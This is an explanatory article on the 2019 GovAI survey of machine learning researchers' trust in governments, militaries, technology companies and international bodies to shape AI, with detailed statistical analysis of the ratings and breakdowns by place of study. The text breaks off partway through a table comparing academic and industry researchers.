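# Machine learning researchers' trust in institutions to develop and govern AI

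## What were the researchers asked, and who answered?

In autumn 2019, several hundred machine learning researchers rated how much they trusted companies, governments, militaries and other organisations to shape advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the public's interest. They trusted scientific associations and international research bodies most, and militaries, the Chinese government, Chinese technology companies and Facebook least.

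The ratings come from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. GovAI was founded in 2018 within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) published the trust results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, along with answers on AI safety, publication norms and military research.

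Everyone invited had published at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two of the largest general conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept a minority. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, or about 25%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers. An accepted paper therefore shows that its author is an active and fairly successful researcher, but not that they are an expert on governments or companies.

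### Why researchers' trust might matter

Zhang and colleagues wanted these researchers' views because they work close to the technology. They can notice new risks, devise technical remedies and choose employers whose values they share. Zhang and colleagues compare these researchers with the expert communities that developed norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer.

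Researchers and engineers can also withhold their work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff had less success that year. Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, but management stood by the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed the staff's weaker position on layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists.

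Some individual employees still leave, while others appeal to governments. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract and resigned in October 2026, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, counted a thousand signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies in July 2026. They asked the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

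In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) used another part of the GovAI questionnaire to study researchers' migration. Of the respondents living outside the United States, 58% gave themselves at least a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Among all respondents, a majority said the political climate influences where they would move.

### The question

The team asked respondents to suppose that certain organisations could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and then to rate how much they trusted each one to do so "in the best interests of the public". Because respondents had to assume that every organisation had this power, the ratings reflect trust in the organisations' intentions more than their abilities.

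The four answers were "no trust at all" (0), "not too much trust" (1), "a fair amount of trust" (2) and "a great deal of trust" (3). Respondents could also choose "I don't know". An organisation's trust rating is the mean of these scores, and the midpoint of the scale is 1.5. A rating near the midpoint can come from most respondents giving middling answers or from a split between high and low trust.

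The list held 21 actors, but some of them appeared only to people who worked in particular countries:

| Type | Actors | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| National | US government; Chinese government | Everyone |
| National | Government and military of the country where the respondent does research | People working outside the US |
| National | US military; Chinese military | People working in the US or China |
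| International | United Nations; European Union; an intergovernmental AI research organisation | Everyone |
| Corporate | Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepMind, Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba | Everyone |
| Other | Non-governmental scientific organisations; Partnership on AI | Everyone |

The intergovernmental research organisation on the list was hypothetical, and the team described it as similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states run jointly. The example of a scientific organisation was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. By "European Union" the team meant both the EU's government and institutions within its borders, such as universities, but respondents saw only the name and many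 may have thought only of the government.

Zhang and colleagues took most of the companies from a 2018 survey of the American public so that they could compare the researchers' answers with the public's. With advice from experts on China's AI industry, they added three leading Chinese technology companies, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. The 2018 survey had listed OpenAI as an example of a non-profit. In March 2019, six months before the researchers answered, OpenAI announced a hybrid structure with a "capped-profit" company, and the team placed it among the corporate actors.

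The survey showed each respondent five actors chosen at random from the list, which kept the task short but left most actors with between 99 and 134 ratings. Because the people who rated Google and the people who rated Facebook were drawn at random from the same pool, a large difference between the two ratings reflects the companies rather than differences between the raters.

That reasoning doesn't hold for the actors that only researchers in certain countries could rate. Researchers who said they worked in the United States could rate the US government by name, but they never rated "the government of the country where they do research", so this item mostly measures opinions of other governments. People working in the United States gave nearly all the ratings of the two named militaries: 56 of the 60 for the US military and 60 of the 66 for the Chinese military. A respondent in Paris or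 Toronto could rate their own country's military but not the American or Chinese one.

In all, 434 people gave 2,288 ratings, slightly more than five each. The 118 ratings beyond five per person are close in number to the 126 ratings of the US and Chinese militaries, which suggests that at least some people saw one of those militaries in addition to five other institutions.

Zhang and colleagues replaced "I don't know" and missing answers with an overall mean, regardless of which version of the question the person had seen. If they took that mean across all actors, this would pull the ratings of unfamiliar organisations towards the middle. The effect is probably small, because they planned to add a variable to their statistical models wherever such answers exceeded 10% of the total, and their models of trust contain no such variable.

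### The sample

The team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019. As an incentive, one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery. The median respondent took 17.4 minutes.

GovAI sent most invitations to researchers who had published at the two conferences in 2018. It also re-invited a smaller group who had published there in 2015 and had answered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues on AI's future progress. GovAI followed that survey in choosing the conferences.

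Published accounts count the responses slightly differently. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, attribute all 524 responses to the 2,652 authors from 2018, a rate of 20%, and separately count 84 replies from 352 people in the older group. In either account, at least four in five of the people invited did not respond. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also report that a technical error left some questions out of the questionnaire for part of the sample. The team sent a corrected version, which respondents completed between 10 and 14 March 2020, so some answers in the wider survey came about five months after the rest.

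Respondents worked or studied in 27 countries. Zwetsloot and colleagues list 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France, 22 each in Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 21 in China, with no country recorded for 72. Nearly half of those with a known location were in the United States, and the evidence on opinion inside China comes from very few people. Men made up 91% of respondents, about the same share as among the people who did not answer (89%).

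Zhang and colleagues also warn that their choice of conferences may under-represent industry researchers who build products and rarely publish. It may miss people who work on approaches to AI other than machine learning, and it probably favours theoretical over applied work. Because the authors had promised respondents privacy, they released detailed breakdowns but not individual answers, so outsiders cannot test combinations that the breakdowns omit.

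### How precise a rating is

Google, for example, received 131 ratings, with a mean of 1.35 and a standard error of 0.07. The standard error measures how much a mean would vary between samples of the same size from the same population. In its simplest form, it is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers around the mean) divided by the square root of the number of answers. For Google, that is about 0.8 divided by the square root of 131, or 0.07.

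The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean:

1.35 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or roughly 1.21 to 1.49.

If the team repeated the survey many times and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the mean for the whole population. Google's interval lies just below the middle of the scale.

The margin of error is wider for the difference between two organisations' ratings than for a single rating, because chance affects both. With standard errors of 0.07 each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10, so a gap of less than 0.2 could easily be chance. This calculation treats the ratings as independent, which is only roughly true because some people rated both organisations. Zhang and colleagues' own tests adjust for the same person giving several ratings.

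### Who did not answer

Confidence intervals account for random sampling error but not for non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. To look for this bias, the GovAI team collected public information about the careers of a random sample of 446 non-respondents.

| Characteristic | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
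| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |

The academic and industry shares add up to more than 100% because some people hold posts in both. The h-index combines productivity with influence. A researcher has an h-index of 14 if 14 of their papers have at least 14 citations each, but they do not have 15 papers with at least 15 each. Respondents were thus more academic and more junior, perhaps because a chance at $250 appeals more to a doctoral student than to a senior scientist at a technology company.

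Zhang and colleagues then used a multiple regression, which estimates the link between each characteristic and responding while holding the others constant. Academics and researchers with a low h-index were still more likely to respond. The link with being a PhD student was no longer statistically significant, presumably because most PhD students are also academics with few citations. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

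The figures suggest that the surplus of academics in the sample had little effect on the trust ratings. Academics rated scientific organisations at 2.17 and people in industry rated them at 1.77, one of the widest gaps between the two groups. Moving 12% of the sample from academia to industry would lower the overall rating by about 0.12 × 0.40, or 0.05, which is less than the rating's standard error of 0.06. A similar adjustment would raise the US military's rating by about as much. The effect of seniority is harder to judge, because the breakdowns of trust do not separate students from professors or researchers with high h-indexes from those with low ones.

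Career records also contain no information about attitudes. People who care about AI governance may have been more willing to complete GovAI's 15-minute questionnaire, and they may trust international bodies more than their colleagues do. Because 83% of the invited researchers did not respond, even a moderate difference of that kind would affect the results. If non-respondents trusted an organisation half a point less than respondents did, its true rating would be about 0.4 lower than the published one, several times the margin in a typical confidence interval.

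Non-response is less likely to have distorted the order of the ratings than their level. If non-respondents trusted every institution less, by about the same amount, including them would lower all the ratings but leave the order the same. The gap of about 1.5 points between scientific organisations and Facebook would close only if non-respondents, on average, trusted Facebook more than scientific organisations.

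## Which institutions did researchers trust most and least?

Researchers in the GovAI survey most trusted non-governmental scientific organisations such as AAAI, giving them a mean rating of 2.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. They least trusted the Chinese military, with a mean of 0.30. Zhang and colleagues published the mean, standard error and number of ratings for each of the 21 actors. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

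| Type | Actor | Trust rating | Standard error | Number of ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and mixed | Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 0.06 | 104 | 2.00 to 2.24 |
| Scientific and mixed | Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 0.06 | 103 | 1.77 to 2.01 |
| International | Intergovernmental AI research organisation | 2.08 | 0.06 | 114 | 1.96 to 2.20 |
| International | European Union | 1.98 | 0.06 | 114 | 1.86 to 2.10 |
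| International | United Nations | 1.74 | 0.08 | 122 | 1.58 to 1.90 |
| Corporate | OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | 113 | 1.34 to 1.66 |
| Corporate | Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 118 | 1.29 to 1.57 |
| Corporate | DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | 99 | 1.19 to 1.55 |
| Corporate | Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 131 | 1.21 to 1.49 |
| Corporate | Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 117 | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| Corporate | Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 108 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
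| Corporate | Tencent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 116 | 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Corporate | Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 104 | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| Corporate | Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.05 | 131 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Corporate | Baidu | 0.50 | 0.05 | 134 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| National | Government of own country (outside the US) | 1.33 | 0.08 | 100 | 1.17 to 1.49 |
| National | US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 113 | 0.80 to 1.08 |
| National | Military of own country (outside the US) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 106 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
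| National | US military (raters working in the US) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 56 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| National | Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.06 | 115 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| National | Chinese military (raters working in the US) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.14 to 0.46 |

"Own country" means the country where the respondent does research. The figures for the US and Chinese militaries exclude ten ratings from people working in China. Including them lowers the US military's mean to 0.68 and raises the Chinese military's to 0.38. These changes imply that six respondents in China rated the Chinese military about 1.2 on average and four rated the US military close to zero, but ten ratings are too few to draw conclusions about researchers in China.

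### Scientific and international bodies

Researchers gave their five highest ratings to scientific organisations, the CERN-like research body, the EU, the Partnership on AI and the UN. The Partnership on AI was rated 1.89, well above any single company on the list, even though technology companies belong to it. Researchers may have thought that academics and civil society groups in the consortium would restrain the companies, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

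Researchers' trust in scientific and international organisations was moderate on the survey's scale. Zhang and colleagues describe it as high, which it was compared with researchers' trust in the other actors and the American public's trust in similar bodies. The best-rated actor scored only slightly above 2, which stands for "a fair amount of trust". The upper end of its confidence interval is 2.24, far below the 3 that stands for "a great deal of trust".

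Zhang and colleagues did not publish how many people chose each answer, but the standard errors give a rough idea of how much the raters disagreed. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of ratings gives the standard deviation, which is about 0.6 for scientific organisations (0.06 × √104) and about 0.9 for the UN (0.08 × √122).

The mean of 2.12 and standard deviation of 0.6 for scientific organisations would fit a group in which 25% answered "a great deal", 62% "a fair amount" and 13% "not too much". The UN's figures would fit 20% "a great deal", 45% "a fair amount", 24% "not too much" and 11% "no trust at all". Other combinations would fit too, but if the real answers looked like these, few researchers distrusted scientific organisations, while about a third had little or no trust in the UN. Opinions of OpenAI and DeepMind were about as divided as opinions of the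 UN, with standard deviations of roughly 0.85 and 0.9.

The CERN-like organisation did not exist, so respondents could not hold past failures against it, as they could with the UN and the EU. A real research body run by states might have scored lower once it had a budget, a director and disputes among its members. Scientific organisations such as AAAI had a different advantage, because many respondents were rating their own colleagues.

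Zhang and colleagues call it noteworthy that the most trusted bodies played only a small part in developing and managing AI, and they repeat the point in a shorter 2022 version of the article. In 2019, companies were training many of the leading systems, and governments had the power to regulate them. Most of the institutions rated highest would therefore have needed much more money or authority to "strongly shape" AI, as the question asked respondents to suppose.

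### Companies and governments

Technology companies received a mean of 0.98 across 1,171 ratings, very close to "not too much trust". Company means ranged from 1.50 for OpenAI to 0.50 for Baidu, so the overall mean depends heavily on which companies the team chose to list. The seven Western companies alone averaged about 1.18, which is 0.2 above the overall mean, and the three Chinese companies averaged about 0.58.

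Researchers trusted several technology companies more than the US government. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google all scored between 1.35 and 1.50, near the midpoint of the scale, while the US government scored 0.94. Google scored lowest of the four, but its lead of 0.41 over the US government is about four times the standard error of that difference. DeepMind, which Google owns, received almost the same rating as Google. All four companies published AI research, and many respondents had probably read their papers or met their staff at conferences. Familiarity cannot fully explain the ratings, because Facebook also ran a leading AI laboratory and scored only 0.58.

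The US government scored low partly because respondents from every country could rate it. Those working in the United States gave it a somewhat higher 1.11. Researchers elsewhere gave their own governments 1.33, about the same as the whole sample gave Google. Researchers thus trusted their own governments about as much as a few leading companies, and trusted the US government, Apple and Amazon less. The results therefore do not show that they preferred companies to governments in general.

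Press coverage understated some of these differences. In August 2021 the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *AI researchers won't be playing trust fall with Facebook or China* that US institutions had "fared only marginally better". This describes the US military reasonably well, since its rating of 0.73 is only 0.15 above Facebook's. But the US government's rating is 0.36 above Facebook's and 0.56 above the Chinese government's. Microsoft's rating is more than twice Facebook's.

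Researchers trusted militaries less than governments. Those working outside the United States rated their own country's government 1.33 and its military 0.83. Those working in the United States rated the US military 0.73. Because separate groups answered these two military items, the small difference between 0.83 and 0.73 could equally reflect differences between the raters or between the militaries. This is less of a problem when comparing the US and Chinese militaries, because the survey software randomly assigned one of the two to each eligible respondent. US-based researchers rated the US military 0.43 points higher than the Chinese military.

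Facebook was the exception among the American companies. Its rating of 0.58 was almost identical to Alibaba's, 0.30 below Amazon's and less than half of Google's. The survey took place about eighteen months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal may have contributed to the low rating, but the survey included no question to test this.

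### Which gaps are firm

Zhang and colleagues compared the actors by fitting a linear regression to all 2,288 ratings, with Alibaba as the baseline. Each coefficient estimates how far another actor's mean rating lies above or below Alibaba's. Alibaba's estimated mean is 0.566 and the coefficient for scientific organisations is 1.551, so the estimated mean for scientific organisations is 2.12. An overall F-test rejected the hypothesis that researchers trusted all 21 actors equally (F = 70.07, p < 0.001).

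The same model can test any pair of actors. The EU scored 1.98 and the UN 1.74, a difference of 0.24. With standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.24 ± 0.20, or 0.04 to 0.44. This range excludes zero, so the EU's lead is probably real, though it could be very small. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.010, which means that if researchers in general trusted the two bodies equally, about 1% of samples would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The simple calculation gives a slightly higher p-value, about 0.016, because it uses rounded figures and treats the ratings as independent.

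OpenAI's lead over Google is less certain. The difference is 0.15, with a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.07²), or about 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.36. That range includes a clear preference for OpenAI, no preference and a slight preference for Google. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the survey is weak evidence that researchers trusted OpenAI more than any other company.

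The same method gives these results for other pairs:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own government over own military | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| US military over Chinese military | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| Google over US government | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Google over Apple | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| UN over OpenAI | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.46 |
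| Amazon over Tencent | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Apple over Amazon | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| Scientific organisations over intergovernmental research organisation | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.21 |

Zhang and colleagues state that researchers trusted the Chinese companies significantly less than every American company except Facebook. The narrowest of these gaps is between Amazon and Tencent, and its interval only just excludes zero. The evidence is much stronger for Google and Microsoft, which scored at least 0.66 higher than every Chinese company.

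A list of 21 actors contains 210 pairs. If researchers trusted all the actors equally, testing every pair would still produce about ten results with p below 0.05 on average. A p-value of 0.010 is decent evidence of a difference between the EU and the UN, which are natural to compare, but it would be weak evidence for a pair chosen after looking through the whole table.

The team used the Holm method to correct for making 20 comparisons with Alibaba. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not below 0.05. For example, the Chinese government's rating is 0.188 below Alibaba's, a difference of two and a half standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.012 by itself. Fourteen of the 20 comparisons have smaller p-values, so the method multiplies this one by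 six, to about 0.07, and the difference is no longer significant. After the correction, Alibaba's rating does not differ significantly from those of Tencent, Facebook, Baidu, the US military, the Chinese government or the Chinese military.

The ratings therefore support broad tiers better than an exact ranking. With all the actors in order, only two steps between neighbours exceed 0.15. One is the step of 0.24 between the UN and OpenAI, and the other is the step of 0.28 between researchers' own governments and Apple. These steps divide the list into three groups:

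- **1.74 to 2.12:** scientific organisations, the intergovernmental research organisation, the EU, the Partnership on AI and the UN.
- **1.33 to 1.50:** OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and researchers' own governments outside the United States.
- **0.30 to 1.05:** Apple, the US government, Amazon, all the militaries, Tencent, Facebook, Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese government.

Some boundaries between the groups are sharper than others. The UN's lead over OpenAI might be close to zero, whereas the Partnership on AI is 0.39 ahead and the EU 0.48. In the lowest group, the ratings fall without an obvious break. Apple is clearly above Facebook, by 0.47, but most adjacent institutions are too close to rank.

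### "I don't know" answers

The published rating counts seem to include the means that Zhang and colleagues substituted for "I don't know" and missing answers. The counts average slightly more than five ratings for each of the 434 people, which would be unlikely if the team had dropped those answers.

Replacing missing answers with a mean makes results look more precise than they are. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of a textbook on missing data, Stef van Buuren shows this with air-quality measurements in which 24% of the ozone readings are missing. The observed readings have a standard deviation of 33, which drops to 28.7 when he fills the gaps with their mean, because the added values don't vary. He advises against the method except as a quick fix when only a handful of values are missing.

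The effect on a standard error is easy to work out if the substitute is the actor's own mean. Suppose that a share *f* of the ratings are substitutes. They add nothing to the spread, so the variance shrinks to (1 − *f*) times its proper value. The calculation also treats them as real answers, so it divides by *N* instead of the (1 − *f*)*N* answers that people gave. Together, the two errors make the standard error (1 − *f*) times what it should be:

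published standard error = (1 − *f*) × correct standard error.

The published standard errors would be 5% too small if 5% of answers were substitutes, and 10% too small if 10% were. Correcting for 10% would raise Google's standard error from 0.07 to about 0.078 and widen its interval from 1.21–1.49 to 1.20–1.50. The standard error of the EU's lead over the UN would rise from 0.10 to 0.11, but the lead would still be statistically significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value of about 0.03.

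Zhang and colleagues do not report how often people chose "I don't know" on the trust question. On the survey's other questions, the share who did was 3% for how much priority AI safety should have, 4% for work on lethal autonomous weapons, 5% for military logistics, and 6% for whether institutions should review the ethics of research before publication. The rates were higher in the 2018 survey of the American public, at about 10% to 26% on several questions in GovAI's *Appendix C*.

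Researchers may have found trust in particular organisations harder to judge, and the rate of substitution probably varied by actor. Almost every machine learning researcher knew Google, but some had perhaps never heard of the Partnership on AI, and many outside China would have known little about Tencent. An average rate of 5% could hide a rate of 15% or 20% for the least familiar names. The intervals for those actors would then be too narrow by the same percentage, and part of the apparent agreement about them would come from the substitution.

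The published means could also be slightly off if the substitute was the mean for all actors, about 1.17, instead of the mean for the actor being rated. With 5% of answers replaced this way, the mean without the substitution would be 2.17 for scientific organisations, compared with the published 2.12, and 0.55 for Facebook, compared with 0.58. The published gap between them would then be slightly too small.

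Zhang and colleagues based their approach partly on the standard procedures of the Green Lab, political scientist Donald Green's research group at Columbia University. For background characteristics used as controls in an experiment, such as age, the lab replaces missing values with the mean when no more than 10% are missing. It handles missing outcomes separately. If their pattern looks suspicious, one option is to calculate the result twice, giving the missing answers the lowest possible value and then the highest.

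That stricter test is more relevant because a trust rating is an outcome. Suppose 5% of the ratings for each actor were missing and had been replaced with that actor's mean. If everyone who had not rated scientific organisations had no trust in them, their mean rating would fall to 2.01. If everyone who had not rated Facebook trusted it a great deal, its mean rating would rise to 0.70, which is still 1.3 points lower. The EU would also stay ahead of the UN under equally unfavourable assumptions, by 1.88 to 1.80, but the order would reverse if 10% of the ratings were missing.

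## Did trust depend on where researchers studied and worked?

Researchers who had studied in China trusted Chinese institutions far more than other researchers did, and they trusted several American companies more too. Whether researchers worked in academia or industry made much less difference. Zhang and colleagues broke down the ratings by the country and region where researchers earned their first degree and by type of workplace, and published separate figures for people working in the United States.

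The team looked up where respondents had taken their first degrees, using public information online, and could not find a region for about 15% of them. Each respondent rated only about five actors, so each mean in the breakdown by country is based on just 9 to 32 ratings. Researchers with American degrees gave 526 ratings and those with Chinese degrees gave 346, which suggests about 100 and 65 people respectively.

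### Degrees from China and the United States

The table gives each group's mean, with the number of ratings in brackets. The 95% intervals for the differences are approximate and should be slightly wider for groups this small.

| Actor | Studied in China | Studied in the US | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 1.30 (14) | 0.14 (27) | 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.49 |
| Tencent | 1.59 (17) | 0.54 (23) | 1.05 | 0.67 to 1.43 |
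| Alibaba | 1.31 (18) | 0.41 (32) | 0.90 | 0.48 to 1.32 |
| Chinese military | 1.01 (16) | 0.27 (24) | 0.74 | 0.23 to 1.25 |
| Apple | 1.67 (15) | 1.00 (31) | 0.67 | 0.24 to 1.10 |
| Baidu | 1.00 (19) | 0.44 (32) | 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.97 |
| Facebook | 1.10 (16) | 0.55 (23) | 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.94 |
| Microsoft | 1.90 (16) | 1.38 (30) | 0.52 | 0.10 to 0.94 |
| European Union | 2.06 (16) | 1.64 (25) | 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.84 |
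| OpenAI | 1.81 (21) | 1.44 (24) | 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.80 |
| Google | 1.71 (17) | 1.41 (32) | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.77 |
| Scientific organisations | 2.21 (15) | 1.92 (23) | 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.69 |
| DeepMind | 1.60 (9) | 1.31 (27) | 0.29 | −0.27 to 0.85 |
| Own government (outside the US) | 1.36 (15) | 1.14 (21) | 0.22 | −0.30 to 0.74 |
| Amazon | 1.06 (16) | 0.90 (22) | 0.16 | −0.28 to 0.60 |
| United Nations | 1.85 (19) | 1.73 (22) | 0.12 | −0.41 to 0.65 |
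| Own military (outside the US) | 0.97 (19) | 0.85 (21) | 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation | 2.09 (12) | 2.13 (25) | −0.04 | −0.34 to 0.26 |
| US government | 1.00 (19) | 1.08 (23) | −0.08 | −0.54 to 0.38 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.80 (22) | 2.13 (22) | −0.33 | −0.69 to 0.03 |
| US military | 0.56 (15) | 0.92 (17) | −0.36 | −0.90 to 0.18 |

US-educated researchers gave the Chinese government a mean trust rating of 0.14, so low that nearly all 27 raters must have answered "no trust at all". They rated the US government 0.94 higher. China-educated researchers gave the Chinese government a mean of 1.30, which is still below the middle of the scale, and the US government 1.00, a difference that chance could explain.

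China-educated researchers expressed more trust than US-educated researchers only in companies and Chinese institutions, which is evidence against a general tendency to give higher scores. On average, they rated the five Chinese actors 0.88 higher and the seven Western companies 0.41 higher. The average difference was almost zero across the US government, the US military, the UN, the EU, the research organisation, scientific organisations and the Partnership on AI. Familiarity may explain some of the gap over Tencent or Alibaba, but it is a weak explanation for the gap over the Chinese government, which every respondent knew of.

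Zhang and colleagues also fitted a regression of all the ratings on each respondent's gender, place of study, place of work and type of workplace. Holding the other variables constant, researchers educated in the United States rated the actors 0.36 lower on average than those educated in China, and researchers educated in Europe rated them 0.32 lower. The country where people worked made no detectable difference. The estimate for working in the United States instead of China is 0.005, but its standard error is 0.125, so a difference of about 0.2 in either direction remains possible.

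The ratings of the Chinese military help separate place of study from place of work. Only six of the researchers who rated it worked in China and the rest worked in the United States, so at least ten of the 16 who had studied in China worked in the United States. If all six researchers working in China had also studied there, the ten China-educated researchers in the United States gave the Chinese military an average rating of about 0.9, compared with about 0.2 from the other 50 researchers in the United States.

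The true gaps between the groups may be larger than the published ones, because replacing "I don't know" answers with a mean pulls both groups towards the same number. If a tenth of each group's answers were replaced this way, the published difference for Tencent would be a tenth too small, and the true difference would be about 1.17.

### Western and Chinese companies

Zhang and colleagues examined the company ratings more closely with a regression that contains an interaction term. Such a term allows the effect of one variable to depend on another. Here it allows the gap between Western and Chinese companies to be larger for US-educated researchers than for China-educated ones. The model uses 440 ratings from 159 people:

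trust = 0.457 + 0.707 × W + 0.831 × C − 0.437 × (W × C)

W is 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one. C is 1 for a researcher with a Chinese degree and 0 for a researcher with an American degree. The product W × C equals 1 only when a China-educated researcher rates a Western company, so the last term changes only those ratings. Without it, the model would force both groups to have the same gap. Adding up the terms gives four means:

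| Researchers | Chinese companies | Western companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in the US | 0.46 (87 ratings) | 1.16 (189 ratings) | 0.71 |
| Studied in China | 1.29 (54 ratings) | 1.56 (110 ratings) | 0.27 |

China-educated researchers thus trusted both Western and Chinese companies more, but still rated the Western ones higher on average because they gave high ratings to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Apple. However, they rated Tencent well above Facebook and Amazon, and about level with DeepMind.

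Their preference for Western companies is also uncertain. The standard error of the US-educated gap is 0.075, and the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is 0.154. Because nobody belongs to both groups, the variances add up, and the standard error of the China-educated gap must be

√(0.154² − 0.075²) = 0.13.

The 95% interval for that gap runs from 0.01 to 0.53, so it may be close to zero.

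The two groups do not necessarily differ just because one gap is highly significant and the other only barely so. *p value variability and subgroup testing* illustrates this with an experiment that has an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If the experimenters analyse men and women separately, each half has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Even when the effect is identical in both sexes, half of such experiments will find it in only one sex. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* therefore recommends testing the difference between the groups directly, which the interaction term does.

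Here the direct test does show a difference. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 in their text, but the coefficient and standard error in their table imply about 0.005, which is weaker but still fairly strong evidence.

### Europe and the rest of Asia

In the regional breakdown, researchers educated in China are part of a larger Asian group, which rated the Chinese government 0.61 (37 ratings). The last column gives estimates for people who studied elsewhere in Asia, calculated by removing the China-educated ratings from that group. Rounding could shift these estimates by about 0.02. Most of the North American group had studied in the United States.

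| Actor | Europe | North America | China | Rest of Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.25 (31) | 0.17 (28) | 1.30 (14) | 0.19 (23) |
| Tencent | 0.54 (30) | 0.52 (26) | 1.59 (17) | 0.63 (23) |
| Baidu | 0.33 (29) | 0.40 (35) | 1.00 (19) | 0.40 (27) |
| Microsoft | 1.30 (24) | 1.36 (35) | 1.90 (16) | 1.45 (22) |
| Google | 1.12 (29) | 1.43 (33) | 1.71 (17) | 1.54 (26) |
| Apple | 0.76 (24) | 0.95 (34) | 1.67 (15) | 1.13 (24) |
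| European Union | 1.96 (28) | 1.68 (28) | 2.06 (16) | 2.23 (18) |
| United Nations | 1.81 (33) | 1.68 (25) | 1.85 (19) | 1.36 (23) |
| Own government (outside the US) | 1.64 (22) | 1.17 (24) | 1.36 (15) | 1.26 (24) |

Researchers from the rest of Asia trusted the Chinese government about as little as Europeans and North Americans did, so higher trust in Chinese institutions was limited to people who had studied in China.

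Researchers who had studied in Europe rated the government of the country where they worked 1.64, compared with 1.17 for those who had studied in North America. The European-educated group also rated that government above every company listed, including DeepMind at 1.47 (25 ratings) and Google at 1.12. Those who had studied in North America rated Google above the government. Google and the government received nearly equal ratings across the whole sample, which seems to mask some disagreement between regions.

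The two groups were probably judging different governments, though. People working in the United States did not see this item, so the North Americans who answered it were mostly working abroad or in Canada, and the figure of 1.17 is weak evidence of how Americans at home viewed the US government. Trust in militaries hardly varied with where researchers had studied. Those educated in Europe rated their own country's military 0.88 (24 ratings), those educated in North America 0.83 (24) and those educated in Asia 0.84 (41).

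### Academia and industry

Researchers in industry did not trust technology companies more than academics did. Industry researchers' trust ratings averaged 0.92 across the ten companies, and academics' averaged 1.03. The published breakdowns do not identify employers, so people may have trusted their own company and distrusted its competitors.

| Actor | Academia | Industry | Difference | 95% interval |
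|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 2.17 (80) | 1.77 (25) | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1.55 (92) | 1.21 (19) | 0.34 | −0.05 to 0.73 |
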